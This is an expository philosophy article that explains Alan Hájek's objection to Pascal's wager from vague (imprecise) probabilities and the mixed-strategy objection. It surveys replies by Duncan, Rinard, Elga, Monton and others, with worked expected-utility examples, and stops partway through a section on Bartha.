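# Hájek's vague-probability objection to Pascal's wager

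## Pascal's wager and Hájek's objection from vague probability

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God based on the rewards of belief rather than on evidence that God exists. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, sketched it in his unfinished *Pensées*. According to the modern version, even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, so a rational person must wager for God. The philosopher Alan Hájek's objection in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager* (2000) starts from the fact that people rarely have an exact number in mind for how likely something is. A person's probability for God's existence may instead cover a range. If the range goes down to zero, Hájek argued, rationality does not require that person to wager for God.

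Wagering for God means believing in God or taking steps meant to lead to belief. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) interprets Pascal as meaning a way of life that fosters belief and is kept up until death. Anyone who does not take up that life has wagered against God, which is why Pascal tells his reader "you must wager."

### The three premises and the calculation

The *Pensées* contain several arguments for wagering. The one usually called Pascal's wager relies on expected utility, which is the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected utility is half of 10 minus half of 1, or 4.5, so it beats declining, which is worth 0. The wager applies the same reasoning to God's existence and has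 three premises.

1. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence some positive probability, p.
2. The payoffs are those in the table below, where f1, f2 and f3 are finite numbers.
3. Rationality requires a person to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Do not wager | f2 | f3 |

The infinite payoff is salvation. The right-hand column gives the values of a religious life and a secular one if God does not exist. Some readers set f2 at minus infinity, to stand for hell. Hájek and Jackson keep it finite because Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. As a running example, let f1 be 5, f2 be 0 and f3 be 10, so a religious life has 5 fewer units of well-being than a secular one if there is no God.

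The expected utilities are then:

- wagering: (∞ × p) + f1(1 − p) = ∞
- not wagering: (f2 × p) + f3(1 − p), which is some finite number

Infinity exceeds every finite number, so by the third premise a rational person must wager.

The calculation works because infinity does not shrink when multiplied by a small positive probability. Suppose p is one in a thousand. A prize of a million units would then contribute a thousand units of expected utility, and a prize of a billion would contribute a million. An infinite prize is bigger than any finite prize, so its contribution is bigger than any finite number, and the same reasoning works if p is one in a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, an entry by Hájek, states the two rules involved: infinity times any positive real number is infinity, and so is infinity plus any real number. Pascal therefore does not need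 to say how probable God's existence is, as long as the probability is positive.

A finite prize with probability zero contributes nothing to expected utility, however large it is, and the usual convention extends this to infinite prizes: 0 × ∞ = 0. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that this convention is standard in probability theory and measure theory, but grants that one could contest it here. Rejecting it would not help Pascal, because the expected utility of wagering at probability zero would then be undefined, and so not greater than f3. Under the convention, the expected utility of wagering is infinite for every positive p, however small, but drops to f1 when p is zero.

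### Strict atheists

Anyone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero, whom Hájek calls a strict atheist, therefore escapes the wager. For them, wagering is worth f1 and not wagering is worth f3, and the three premises don't imply that f1 is larger. In the running example, f1 is 5 and f3 is 10. Someone might assign zero because they conclude that the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being contradicts itself. They might also hold that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, which allows assigning zero to God's existence and one to God's non-existence.

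According to Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, Hájek took the point about strict atheists from the philosopher Graham Oppy but then dropped it, because he doubted that most self-described non-believers are so certain. The point also has an obvious reply, since Pascal's first premise already counts the strict atheist as irrational, and a probability of exactly zero does look dogmatic when the evidence falls short of proof. Hájek wanted an exception that would cover more people and be harder to dismiss.

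### Probabilities that cover a range

Duncan explains vague probability with the sale of a house. Hardly any seller thinks that the probability of getting the asking price is 0.637, but many would say that they are at least as likely as not to get it. The natural way to represent that opinion is with a range from 1/2 to 1, rather than a single number. A vague probability, which many authors call an imprecise credence, is a degree of belief represented by such a range. Each exact number in the range is a precisification, one way of making the opinion sharp.

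A theory of rational choice might allow vague probabilities for two reasons. The modest reason is that human beings cannot do better. Hájek and Jackson ask how probable it is that your neighbor has a can of tuna in the pantry, and observe that it may be hard to say even whether the probability is above or below one half. That limitation could be a defect that a better reasoner would overcome. The more ambitious reason is that evidence can be so thin or unspecific that an exact number would misrepresent it, however good the reasoner. Neiva contrasts a coin known to be fair, for which one half is plainly right, with a coin of unknown bias, for which nothing one knows seems to support a particular number. Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, illustrates the idea with the existence of God. Even if someone had all the computers and brain upgrades they liked, a very precise degree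 of belief would still seem to be a mistake. Elga goes on to reject vague probabilities, however, so the more ambitious reason is contested.

Pascal would have difficulty contesting this objection. He wrote that "Reason can decide nothing here" about whether God exists, and that an infinite chaos separates us from the answer. If he is right, the evidence is about as unspecific as evidence can be. Hájek remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that one might take Pascal's words to support a probability that covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

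Hájek's own exception is the skeptical agnostic, whose probability for God's existence covers a range [0, x], including both ends, where x is greater than 0. Not every agnostic is of this kind, and in an earlier paper Hájek argued against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that every agnostic's range should include zero. Such an agnostic is "skeptical" because, on the standard Bayesian account of learning, evidence cannot turn this agnosticism into belief. New evidence multiplies a probability by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero, so evidence can change x but cannot raise the bottom of the range.

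In a passage that Duncan quotes, Hájek mentions two signs that a person has such a range. The person might agree that the probability could be as low as 0 and as high as x, or their betting might show it. For example, someone with the range [0, 0.1] would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if God exists, and would not sell one for less than ten cents.

### The argument

A range of probabilities raises a difficulty for the third premise, because an option then has an expected utility for each precisification instead of a single one. Hájek handles this by comparing the options point by point. He evaluates both at each number in the range and calls one better only if it is better at all of them. Duncan reconstructs his argument as follows.

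1. Rationality permits a person to have a vague probability for God's existence over the range [0, x].
2. At the precisification p = 0, wagering is worth f1 and not wagering is worth f3.
3. At every other precisification, wagering is worth infinity and not wagering is worth something finite.
4. If f1 is less than f3, not wagering is better at zero and wagering is better everywhere else. In Hájek's phrase there is "no univocal answer".
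5. So it is not the case that rationality requires this person to wager.

In the running example, with the range [0, 0.1], the comparison looks like this at four of the infinitely many points.

| Precisification | Wager | Do not wager | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 5 | 10 | Not wagering |
| p = 0.000001 | ∞ | 9.99999 | Wagering |
| p = 0.01 | ∞ | 9.9 | Wagering |
| p = 0.1 | ∞ | 9 | Wagering |

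The value of not wagering varies continuously between 9 and 10, while the value of wagering is either 5 or infinity. The verdict depends only on f1 and f3. Raising x doesn't change it, and neither does changing f2, because f2 is multiplied by zero at the bottom of the range and outweighed by infinity everywhere else.

If f1 is instead 12, a religious life is happier even in a world without God. The comparison at zero becomes 12 against 10, so wagering is better at every point in the range and Pascal's conclusion holds again. Hájek accepts this. He also accepts Pascal's conclusion when f1 equals f3, because the wagerer is then at least as well off either way and better off if God exists. His verdict on this tie does not quite fit point-by-point comparison, since neither option is better at zero. Neiva allows a person to decline to wager as long as declining is at least as good at some point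 in the range, and so reaches the opposite verdict on the tie.

Pascal's remarks give conflicting evidence about whether f1 or f3 is larger in real life. He imagines an opponent who protests, "I may perhaps wager too much", and answers by comparing a finite stake with an infinite prize, which suggests that a wagerer does have something to lose. But near the end of the same passage, he promises that those who wager will be faithful, humble, generous and truthful, and will gain "in this life". If this promise holds for everyone, Hájek's objection fails, but the original argument is then hardly needed, because wagering is better whether or not God exists, even without an infinite reward. Neiva thinks that only empirical findings about happiness could settle the comparison, and adds that Pascal's expected-utility argument was never supposed to depend on it. Even a successful defence on this point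 has to address a question about earthly well-being that the infinite prize was meant to make irrelevant.

### A single point in the range

Hájek's objection fails if the skeptical agnostic's range excludes zero. If the range is every number above 0 up to and including 0.1, wagering has infinite expected value at each of those probabilities, however small, so not wagering never comes out ahead. Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, argues that the wager succeeds against an agent whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1/100 but fails against one whose range includes zero. A person can therefore be very vague about the probability that God exists and still have to wager, as long as zero is not among the precisifications.

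This depends heavily on whether the range includes zero, a distinction that is hard to find in anyone's actual state of mind. Unspecific evidence is a reason for a wide range, but not obviously for one that includes zero. Betting does not reveal the difference either. Someone whose range comes arbitrarily close to zero without including it may refuse to pay anything for the $1 ticket, just as the skeptical agnostic does. At one cent, the ticket is a bad buy on every precisification below 0.01, and the same problem arises at any lower price, so no positive price makes buying better throughout the range. The behavior that Hájek offers as a sign of the range [0, x] is therefore equally a sign of a range that excludes zero, and the two ranges have opposite results for the wager.

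Hájek can reply that the wager's conclusion is about every rational person, so a single exception refutes it. He only has to show that rationality permits a range that includes zero, not that it requires one or that such ranges are common. The exception does have to be a rational person, however. Duncan and Rinard both attack the argument by denying that a rational person's range may include zero.

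The exception also doesn't cover a person who gives God's existence a probability of exactly 0.1, although Hájek argued in his 2003 paper that the wager is invalid for such a person too, for a separate reason. Even for the skeptical agnostic, Hájek concludes only that declining to wager is not irrational. Wagering would be irrational only if not wagering were better at every probability in the agnostic's range, and it is better at only one of infinitely many. His conclusion therefore gives no reason to think that someone with the same range who does wager has made a mistake.

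### Many people or one person

Hájek thought Pascal's method resembled his own. Supervaluation is a theory of vague language on which a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. If a man counts as bald wherever one draws the line, "he is bald" is true, and if the answer varies with the line, the sentence is neither true nor false. Hájek observed that Pascal was doing "something analogous to supervaluating", since his conclusion is supposed to hold for every probability function except the strict atheist's. Pascal presumably thought of those functions as the opinions of different people. One can equally think of them as ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. The strict atheist's function is then one point in an agnostic's range, where it raises the same problem for the wager.

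The comparison shows that the last step of Hájek's argument assumes that rationality requires only what every precisification requires. For the skeptical agnostic in the running example, the sentence "rationality requires this person to wager" is false at zero and true at every other probability in that person's range, so a supervaluationist should call it neither true nor false. Hájek draws the stronger conclusion that rationality does not require wagering. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, another paper by Rinard, applies supervaluationism strictly. It defends a view on which it is indeterminate whether an action is permissible if some of a person's probability functions permit it and others do not. On that view, the skeptical agnostic is not clearly permitted to decline. Hájek's conclusion follows if one adds the assumption about what rationality requires, which seems a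 fair standard for an argument meant to compel belief.

### Having no probability at all

A vague probability is different from a missing one. Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* lists four separate cases: assignments of zero, infinitesimal assignments (positive but smaller than every positive real number), vague assignments, and "no assignment whatsoever". Some philosophers think Pascal's remark about reason fits the last case best. If we have no evidence either way, we can't name any probability, even one half, without pretending to have some.

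A person who has no probability for God's existence cannot compare wagering with not wagering, because infinity times a missing number has no value and so wagering has no expected utility. A person whose probability covers the whole range from 0 to 1 can still do the calculation at each point, and fails to get a single answer only because the result at zero differs from the rest. If f1 were 12 in the running example, this second person would have to wager, but the first would still be unable to do the calculation.

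The two conditions also differ over time. Duncan reports that Hájek was willing to treat decisions without probabilities as decisions with a probability vague over the whole range [0, 1], and objects that this makes ignorance permanent. Standard updating cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, so someone who started with that range would keep it whatever happened. In ordinary ignorance, by contrast, a person who has no idea how a strange coin will land can form an opinion by watching it tossed for an hour.

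## Whether the range may include zero, and how to choose if it does

Duncan makes a similar complaint about the skeptical agnostic, whom no evidence can turn into a believer. Duncan is not a believer either, but can imagine experiences that would change that. A booming voice might come from above and a sea might part in front of many witnesses with cameras. Or the voice might be followed by a proof, written in the sky, of Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that dates from 1742. Duncan's term for someone whom even this could not persuade is "dogmatic agnostic". Hájek's two signs of such a range, what the person will say and how they will bet, show that people can have it, but not that having it is rational.

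### What evidence does to the range

Evidence can still move the top of this agnostic's range. Suppose they witness something a thousand times more likely if God exists than if not. In the running example, the top rises from 0.1 to about 0.99, while the bottom stays at zero. Neiva, who sides with Duncan, points out that favorable evidence can therefore widen the range and leave the person more uncertain. If the range ever shrinks to a single number, that number must be zero, and Neiva sees no good reason to exclude every other number from the start.

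A range that excludes zero can behave in almost the same way. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. Someone whose range for "all green" is 0 to 1 draws four billion marbles, replacing each one, and all are green. Their range is still 0 to 1, whether or not it includes the endpoints. Similarly, if someone's range for God's existence is every number above 0 up to 0.1, the evidence in the last paragraph raises every number in it, but the new range still comes arbitrarily close to zero. That person has to wager, yet is about as hard to persuade as the skeptical agnostic. If a range is irrational because evidence can't persuade the person who holds it, then a rational range must start some distance above zero. This would help Pascal's argument, but it requires much more than excluding zero.

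Duncan also asks whether it could be rational to refuse to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists, and takes the range [0, x] to imply refusal. With the range [0, 0.1], the bet's expected gain is minus one cent at zero and almost $10 million at the top. Buying is better at every probability above one in ten billion. Under point-by-point comparison, the range therefore permits both buying and refusing. A more cautious rule that considers only the worst precisification requires refusal. Even permitting refusal may seem odd, since a penny is a trivial price. But, as with the $1 ticket, a range that excludes zero but comes arbitrarily close to it gives the same verdict, so the bet gives no special reason to exclude zero itself.

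### Regularity and its limits

Rinard argues in the 2018 chapter that no rational person's range for any contingent proposition, one that could have been true or false, includes zero. According to Neiva, this principle rests on the requirement that every precisification rank a contingent proposition strictly above a contradiction and strictly below a tautology. This requirement implies regularity, the proposed rule that only impossible propositions may get probability zero.

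One argument for the principle compares how confident a person should be in different claims. Rinard's 2013 paper reports a version by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. It holds that, before any empirical evidence comes in, a person should be more confident of P than of Q if Q entails P but P does not entail Q. Let P be "God exists" and Q be "God exists and this fair coin will land heads". P seems clearly more likely. But on a precisification that gives P probability zero, Q also has probability zero, so neither is more likely. If a comparison counts as settled only when every precisification agrees, the skeptical agnostic is not definitely more confident of P. Hájek could accept that result, but it is uncomfortable, and answering "I don't know" about God's existence does not obviously justify the same answer about this comparison.

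Neiva objects that regularity, taken as a general rule, conflicts with ordinary learning. Someone who sees a coin land heads and updates in the standard way gives "it landed tails" probability zero from then on, although it could have landed tails. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom. The probability that it decays at exactly noon is zero, because there are uncountably many instants at which it might decay, yet decay at noon is possible. A person could therefore give God's existence probability zero without being certain that there is no God.

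Neiva accepts regularity only for a person's initial opinions, and mainly where there are finitely many possibilities. The case against zero therefore depends on the idea of God in particular. Neiva sees nothing incoherent in the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect being, and concludes that even an atheist should grant the existence of such a being some initial plausibility. This argument is more modest than Rinard's, and anyone who thinks the idea of God is contradictory will reject it.

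Rinard's principle also applies only if God's existence is contingent. Hájek and Jackson note that philosophers of religion commonly think God exists necessarily or not at all. On that view, if God does not exist, God's existence is impossible, and regularity allows it probability zero. The coin comparison also fails, because an impossible proposition entails everything. Hájek and Jackson still doubt that this makes an extreme probability reasonable. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is also either necessarily true or necessarily false, but a person with no proof either way should not be certain of the answer.

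Hájek has since defended very wide ranges for contingent propositions as well. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, argue that some propositions cannot have an exact probability. Dorr (2023), in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, illustrates their argument with a fair spinner whose rim is made of black and white points, scattered so irregularly that the white points have no definite total length. The chance of landing on white then has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. If opinions may match chances, a rational person's probability for white may cover the whole range from 0 to 1, contrary to Rinard's principle.

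Dorr replies with a second, ordinary spinner, one third of whose rim is white. A fair coin decides which of the two spinners an observer gets, and the spinner lands on white in ten of thirty spins. The observer should become more confident of having the ordinary spinner. But if the strange spinner's chance of producing that sequence ranges from 0 to 1, the lower end of the observer's probability for the ordinary one drops from one half to about five in a billion. Dorr concludes that opinions may not always match chances in this way. Even if Isaacs and colleagues are right, they have refuted only a general ban on zero, and nobody's uncertainty about God comes from a set of points without a length.

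Hájek and Jackson mention that the range could start at a positive infinitesimal instead of at zero, which would satisfy regularity and leave the range almost unchanged. Whether the person must then wager depends on how large the reward is relative to the infinitesimal. Suppose salvation is worth ω, an infinite number in a system that also contains infinitesimals, and the bottom of the range is 1/ω. Multiplying the two gives 1, so in the running example wagering is worth just under 6 at that point and not wagering just under 10, and Hájek's argument survives. If the bottom of the range is instead 1/√ω, the product is √ω, which is still infinite, and wagering wins. It is hard to see what could make one of these numbers rather than the other a correct description of someone's opinion. The change doesn't answer Duncan either, because evidence that multiplies an infinitesimal by a finite factor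 leaves it infinitesimal.

### Six rules for choosing

Suppose that a rational person may have the range [0, 0.1] after all. In the running example, wagering is then worth either 5 or infinity, and not wagering is worth between 9 and 10. Duncan suggests treating this as a choice under uncertainty and applying textbook rules to the expected utilities instead of to payoffs. Neiva compares five rules, but only maximin is also one of Duncan's. The table gives the results of six rules, first for the running example and then for a version in which God punishes non-wagerers infinitely (f2 = −∞).

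| Rule | Permits an option if | Running example | Infinite punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other option's lowest | Must not wager | Must wager |
| Maximax | its highest expected utility is at least as high as the other option's highest | Must wager | Must wager |
| Minimax regret | the most it can fall short of the other option is no more than the reverse | Must wager | Must wager |
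| Optimism-pessimism average | a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities is at least as high as the other option's | Must wager | Must wager |
| Maximality | the other option is not better at every precisification | May do either | May do either |
| Interval dominance | its highest expected utility is at least as high as the other option's lowest | May do either | May do either |

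Maximin favors not wagering, because the worst case is 5 for wagering and 9 for not wagering. Maximax favors wagering, because the best case is infinity for wagering and 10 for not wagering. Minimax regret also favors wagering, since a wagerer can fall short by at most 5, when p is zero, while a non-wagerer can fall short by an infinite amount. The optimism-pessimism rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, which for wagering is infinite if the best case gets any positive weight, even one in a million. The rule therefore requires wagering unless the best case gets no weight, which makes it the same as maximin.

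Maximality compares the options point by point, so it gives Hájek's result. A related rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one precisification. Neiva notes that the two rules agree whenever there are only two options.

Duncan concludes that vague probabilities do not defeat the wager, because minimax regret and the optimism-pessimism average both require wagering. But Hájek's agnostic has good reason to reject the average. Giving weight w to the top of the range, 0.1, and the remaining weight to zero has the same effect on the decision as giving God's existence the exact probability 0.1w, so the rule supplies the positive probability that the agnostic declined to name. Minimax regret supplies no probability, but it makes the infinite shortfall at positive probabilities outweigh the finite shortfall at zero, however little of the range lies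 above zero. Someone who thinks zero is a serious possibility need not accept that either.

### Two lotteries

Duncan's objection to comparing whole sets of values is more troublesome for Hájek. In a footnote, Hájek considered a rule on which one option is definitely better only if each of its possible expected utilities exceeds every one of the other's. For two options this amounts to interval dominance. Duncan offers a free choice between two lottery tickets:

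- Lottery A pays $3,000, with a chance of winning somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so its expected value is between $0 and $2,000.
- Lottery B pays $5,997, with a chance of winning somewhere between 1/3 and 1, so its expected value is between $1,999 and $5,997.

Hájek's rule does not settle the choice, because the sets overlap between $1,999 and $2,000. Yet B looks like the obvious choice, and B is also the choice under maximin, minimax regret and the optimism-pessimism average.

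Hájek's main argument compares options point by point, so Duncan's example does not directly refute it. But point-by-point comparison has the same problem if the two chances can vary independently. A is worth a dollar more than B on the precisification where A's chance is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so maximality permits choosing A for the sake of one dollar in one extreme case. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt the rule that lets the skeptical agnostic decline to wager, because the case for declining also rests on one extreme precisification.

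Another defect of interval dominance is that it can compare one option at one probability with the other option at a different probability. Suppose the range is the same and f1 is 12, f2 is 100 and f3 is 10. Wagering is then better at every precisification, so maximality requires it. Interval dominance nevertheless permits not wagering, because not wagering is worth 19 when p is 0.1 and wagering is worth only 12 when p is 0. Maximality is therefore the better rule for Hájek's argument.

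### Maximin and punishment

Maximin is the only rule in the table that forbids wagering in the running example, and Duncan argues that this result is fragile. If f2 is less than f3, not wagering has its lowest value at the top of the range, where God is most probable. Maximin then permits not wagering if

f2·x + f3(1 − x) ≥ f1.

Rearranging gives x(f2 − f3) ≥ f1 − f3. Dividing by f2 − f3, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

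x ≤ (f1 − f3)/(f2 − f3).

The numerator reflects what a mistaken wagerer loses, and the denominator reflects what a non-wagerer loses if God exists. In the running example the threshold is −5/−10, or one half, so under maximin a person with the range [0, 0.1] may decline to wager, but a person with the range [0, 0.6] must wager. If God's punishment is a thousand times as bad as mistaken belief, the threshold falls to one in a thousand, and a person with the range [0, 0.1] must wager too.

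Adding infinite punishment lowers the threshold to zero. Not wagering is then worth minus infinity at every positive probability, so maximin requires wagering however small x is. Duncan infers that "Only strict atheists are off the hook." That is true under Duncan's rules, but under maximality the skeptical agnostic may still decline to wager. Since zero times infinity is taken to be zero, punishment contributes nothing at p = 0, where not wagering is still worth 10 and wagering 5.

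Duncan also doubts that maximin is suitable here, whichever choice it supports. Suppose one lottery pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and $200 otherwise, while another pays $99 for red and $10,000 otherwise. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible extra $9,800 to get one more dollar in the worst case. The political philosopher John Rawls therefore limited the rule to cases where probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the chosen option's worst case is satisfactory, and the rejected option's worst case is intolerable. A religious life in a world without God is generally not intolerable, so Hájek would be unwise to rely on maximin.

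### Elga's case for exact probabilities

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with vague probabilities is acceptable, so a perfectly rational person has no vague probabilities. His example is someone who cares only about money and whose probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. They know they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it would be irrational to reject both. But Bet A is a bad bet if rain is more than 60% likely, and Bet B is a bad bet if rain is less than 40% likely. Permissive rules such as maximality therefore allow the person to reject each bet when it is offered, and so to give up a certain $5.

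A stricter rule might tell the person to bet as if the probability were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that evidence too unspecific to support an exact probability can hardly support exact betting odds. Another rule might require a person who rejects Bet A to accept Bet B. But the consequences of Bet B are the same whether or not Bet A came first, and Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat the two situations differently.

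Maximin turned out to be an exception. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that a person who uses maximin and thinks ahead will accept both bets, because they can foresee when offered Bet A that taking it will make them want Bet B as protection. This concession doesn't help Hájek much because of how maximin handles punishment. Elga adds that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

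Others reject the conclusion itself. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* and Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) defend vague probabilities against Elga, and Bradley and Steele argue that people who have them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers another reply to Elga, that permissibility can be indeterminate.

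If Elga is right, the skeptical agnostic is not perfectly rational, though vague probabilities might still be the best that human beings can manage. But Elga argues only that a probability must be exact, not which number it should be. The strict atheist's probability of zero is exact, so Pascal would still need a separate argument against it.

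## The mixed-strategy objection

Suppose that a person's probability for God's existence is exact, as Elga thinks it should be, and that it is 0.1. The vague-probability objection doesn't apply to this person. Hájek argues that Pascal's premises still don't require them to wager, because wagering is not the only option with infinite expected utility. They could instead toss a fair coin, wagering for God if it lands heads and not wagering if it lands tails. Letting a chance device decide in this way is a mixed strategy. In the running example, not wagering is worth 9 when p is 0.1, so the coin toss is worth

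½ × ∞ + ½ × 9 = ∞.

Hájek and Jackson give the same calculation for a lottery with a million tickets, only one of which leads to wagering. Its expected utility is still infinite, because a millionth of infinity is infinity. Pascal's third premise requires choosing the option with the highest expected utility, but the coin toss, the lottery and outright wagering are all tied. The premises still rule out one option, making certain not to wager, because it is worth only 9.

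The philosopher Richard Jeffrey noticed that infinite utilities make a 0.99 chance of heaven no better than a 0.01 chance. Antony Duff turned the point against Pascal in *Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities* (1986), and Hájek developed it in his 2003 paper. Both apply it to ordinary actions as well as coin tosses. Someone who goes for a beer might end up wagering for God, and if the probability of that is positive, going for a beer has infinite expected utility. Hájek thinks the same holds even for devil worship. Every action would then be as good as every other, and decision theory could not be used to choose between them. The claim about every action assumes that a rational person never gives zero probability to becoming a wagerer, but the coin toss is enough to make the objection.

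The mixed-strategy objection grants all three of Pascal's premises but denies that the conclusion follows, whereas the vague-probability objection denies the first premise, that p must be positive. One could instead call the second premise false, because Pascal's table of options leaves out the coin toss. Hájek replies that decision theorists normally list only the basic options and treat mixtures of them as automatically available, and that no table could list every mixture anyway. He adds that the choice between these two descriptions may not matter much, since the argument fails either way.

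### Preferring the better chance

George Schlesinger replies in *A Central Theistic Argument* (1994) by adding a tie-breaking rule: among options with the same infinite expected utility, choose the one with the best chance of the prize. For the person in the example, wagering outright gives a 0.1 chance of salvation, the coin toss 0.05, and the lottery one in ten million. *Common objections to Pascal’s wager* (2012) answers the beer example in the same way, since drinking a beer is less likely to lead to heaven than some other actions.

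The rule is very plausible. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, imagine two equally happy heavens. A person has a 0.000001 chance of reaching one and a 0.999999 chance of reaching the other, with annihilation as the alternative. It would be absurd to be indifferent between these two offers. Hájek also finds the rule plausible, but points out that Pascal never stated it, so the original argument remains invalid. This flaw is fairly minor if Pascal can repair the argument by adding one sentence.

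Two other worries are more serious. Bartha argues in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) that the rule looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a general theory of preference. If expected utility measures how good an option is, it is unclear why one of two options with the same expected utility should be better. Hájek and Jackson ask which option has the best chance of salvation for someone who cannot simply decide to believe. The best option might be trying to wager, intending to wager or something else, and Pascal's table included none of these.

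### Losing the toss

In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton (2011) defends Pascal without an extra rule. Suppose the person rolls a die, planning to wager only if it lands on 1, and it lands on 4. They now face the same choice again. If rolling the die was rational the first time, it is rational again, and so on until a 1 comes up. Since a 1 will eventually come up with probability 1, Monton concludes that the person might as well skip the rolling and wager.

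Hájek had discussed losing the coin toss in an endnote, where he compared the toss to fire insurance, which is a good choice even if the house never burns down. He claimed that the loser still has infinite expected utility "whatever you do next." Monton objects that a ticket with a 10% chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost. He is right about the ticket, but Hájek's claim also covers other ways the loser might come to wager. Monton concedes this at the end of his paper. If someone might come to believe in God without trying, their ordinary life as an atheist arguably has infinite expected utility already, and Monton's argument gives them no reason to try. His defence therefore works only for people who can believe or disbelieve at will. He also admits that it does not cover delay. If someone has some chance of living another fifty years, a decision to start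 believing then has infinite expected utility now, and there is no toss to lose in the meantime.

Robertson's reply, *Some Mixed Strategies Can Evade Pascal's Wager* (2012), is that repeated gambles need not end in wagering if the chances shrink quickly enough. Suppose that the chance of having to wager is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The probability of getting through every round without wagering is

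(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…

After one round the product is 3/4, after two it is 2/3, and after three it is 5/8. After k rounds it is (k + 2)/(2(k + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as k grows. A person who follows this plan forever therefore has an even chance of never wagering. Continuing with the plan still has infinite expected utility at every stage, because after k losses the probability that they will eventually wager is 1/(k + 2), which is always positive.

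Easwaran and Monton answered in *Mixed Strategies, Uncountable Times, and Pascal's Wager* (2012). If each round takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits into a short time, and someone who has lost every round then faces the original choice again. Easwaran and Monton argue that a person who takes a positive chance of wagering at uncountably many moments will wager with probability 1. One can group the moments by whether the chance is at least 1/2, at least 1/3, and so on. If every group were finite, one could list all the moments, so they would be countable. Some group must therefore contain infinitely many moments with a chance of at least 1/n, and the probability of losing independent gambles at all of them is zero.

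The mathematics is correct, but nobody can roll a die infinitely many times. Someone who enters the million-ticket lottery once a day for fifty years has about a 1.8% chance of ever having to wager. Monton says that it is rational to skip the rolling and accept the result one fully expects, but this person should expect to die without wagering.

### Hájek's dilemma

Another way to save the wager is to replace ∞ with a quantity that shrinks when multiplied by ½. Hájek himself offers four such versions. One of them uses the surreal numbers, a system that contains many infinite numbers of different sizes. If salvation is worth the surreal number ω, then in the running example with p = 0.1, the options are worth:

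- wagering: 0.1ω + 4.5
- tossing a coin: 0.05ω + 6.75
- not wagering: 9

Wagering is now the best option, because 0.1ω exceeds 0.05ω by an infinite amount. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg, 2011) uses a related number system to prove a version of the theorem that normally justifies maximizing expected utility.

A second version gives each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value, and any difference in heavenly value outweighs every difference in earthly value. A third uses the average happiness per unit of time over an infinite future, so a finite earthly life does not affect the average. The fourth makes the value of salvation finite but very large. In the running example, a reward of five million units is enough to make wagering the best option for anyone who gives God's existence a probability of at least one in a million.

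All four versions are valid, but Hájek thinks none of them would satisfy Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it. Hájek takes this to mean that nothing could be better than salvation. But each version allows for something better: ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is infinitely greater; five million and one is greater than five million; an average happiness of 2 is better than an average of 1; and a third kind of value could outweigh heavenly value. This gives Pascal a dilemma. If halving salvation's value makes no difference, the coin toss is as good as wagering. If halving it makes a difference, then adding to it does too, and salvation is no longer the best possible thing.

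One might reply that human beings have a limited capacity for enjoyment, and that if salvation fills it, a larger reward would be wasted on them. Hájek answers by asking why God did not give them a greater capacity. Hájek and Jackson report two other replies. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the greatest good that human beings, given their nature, could have, even if one can imagine greater ones. Sylvia Wenmackers doubts that a larger number on a scale of value must correspond to a reward. These replies weaken the second half of the dilemma considerably, because Pascal needs salvation to be the best reward there is, and a number system does not determine what rewards there are.

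### Two ways out

Bartha's solution records only how outcomes compare, instead of giving salvation a value of its own. The default is the worst worldly outcome in the table. Salvation has infinite utility relative to a worldly good if any chance of salvation, however small, with the default otherwise, is at least as good as having that worldly good for certain. If everything is measured relative to salvation, salvation scores 1 and every worldly outcome scores 0, so in the example wagering scores 0.1, the coin toss 0.05 and not wagering 0. Schlesinger's rule follows from the theory. Bartha keeps four of the five standard axioms about preference and gives up only continuity, which says that if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

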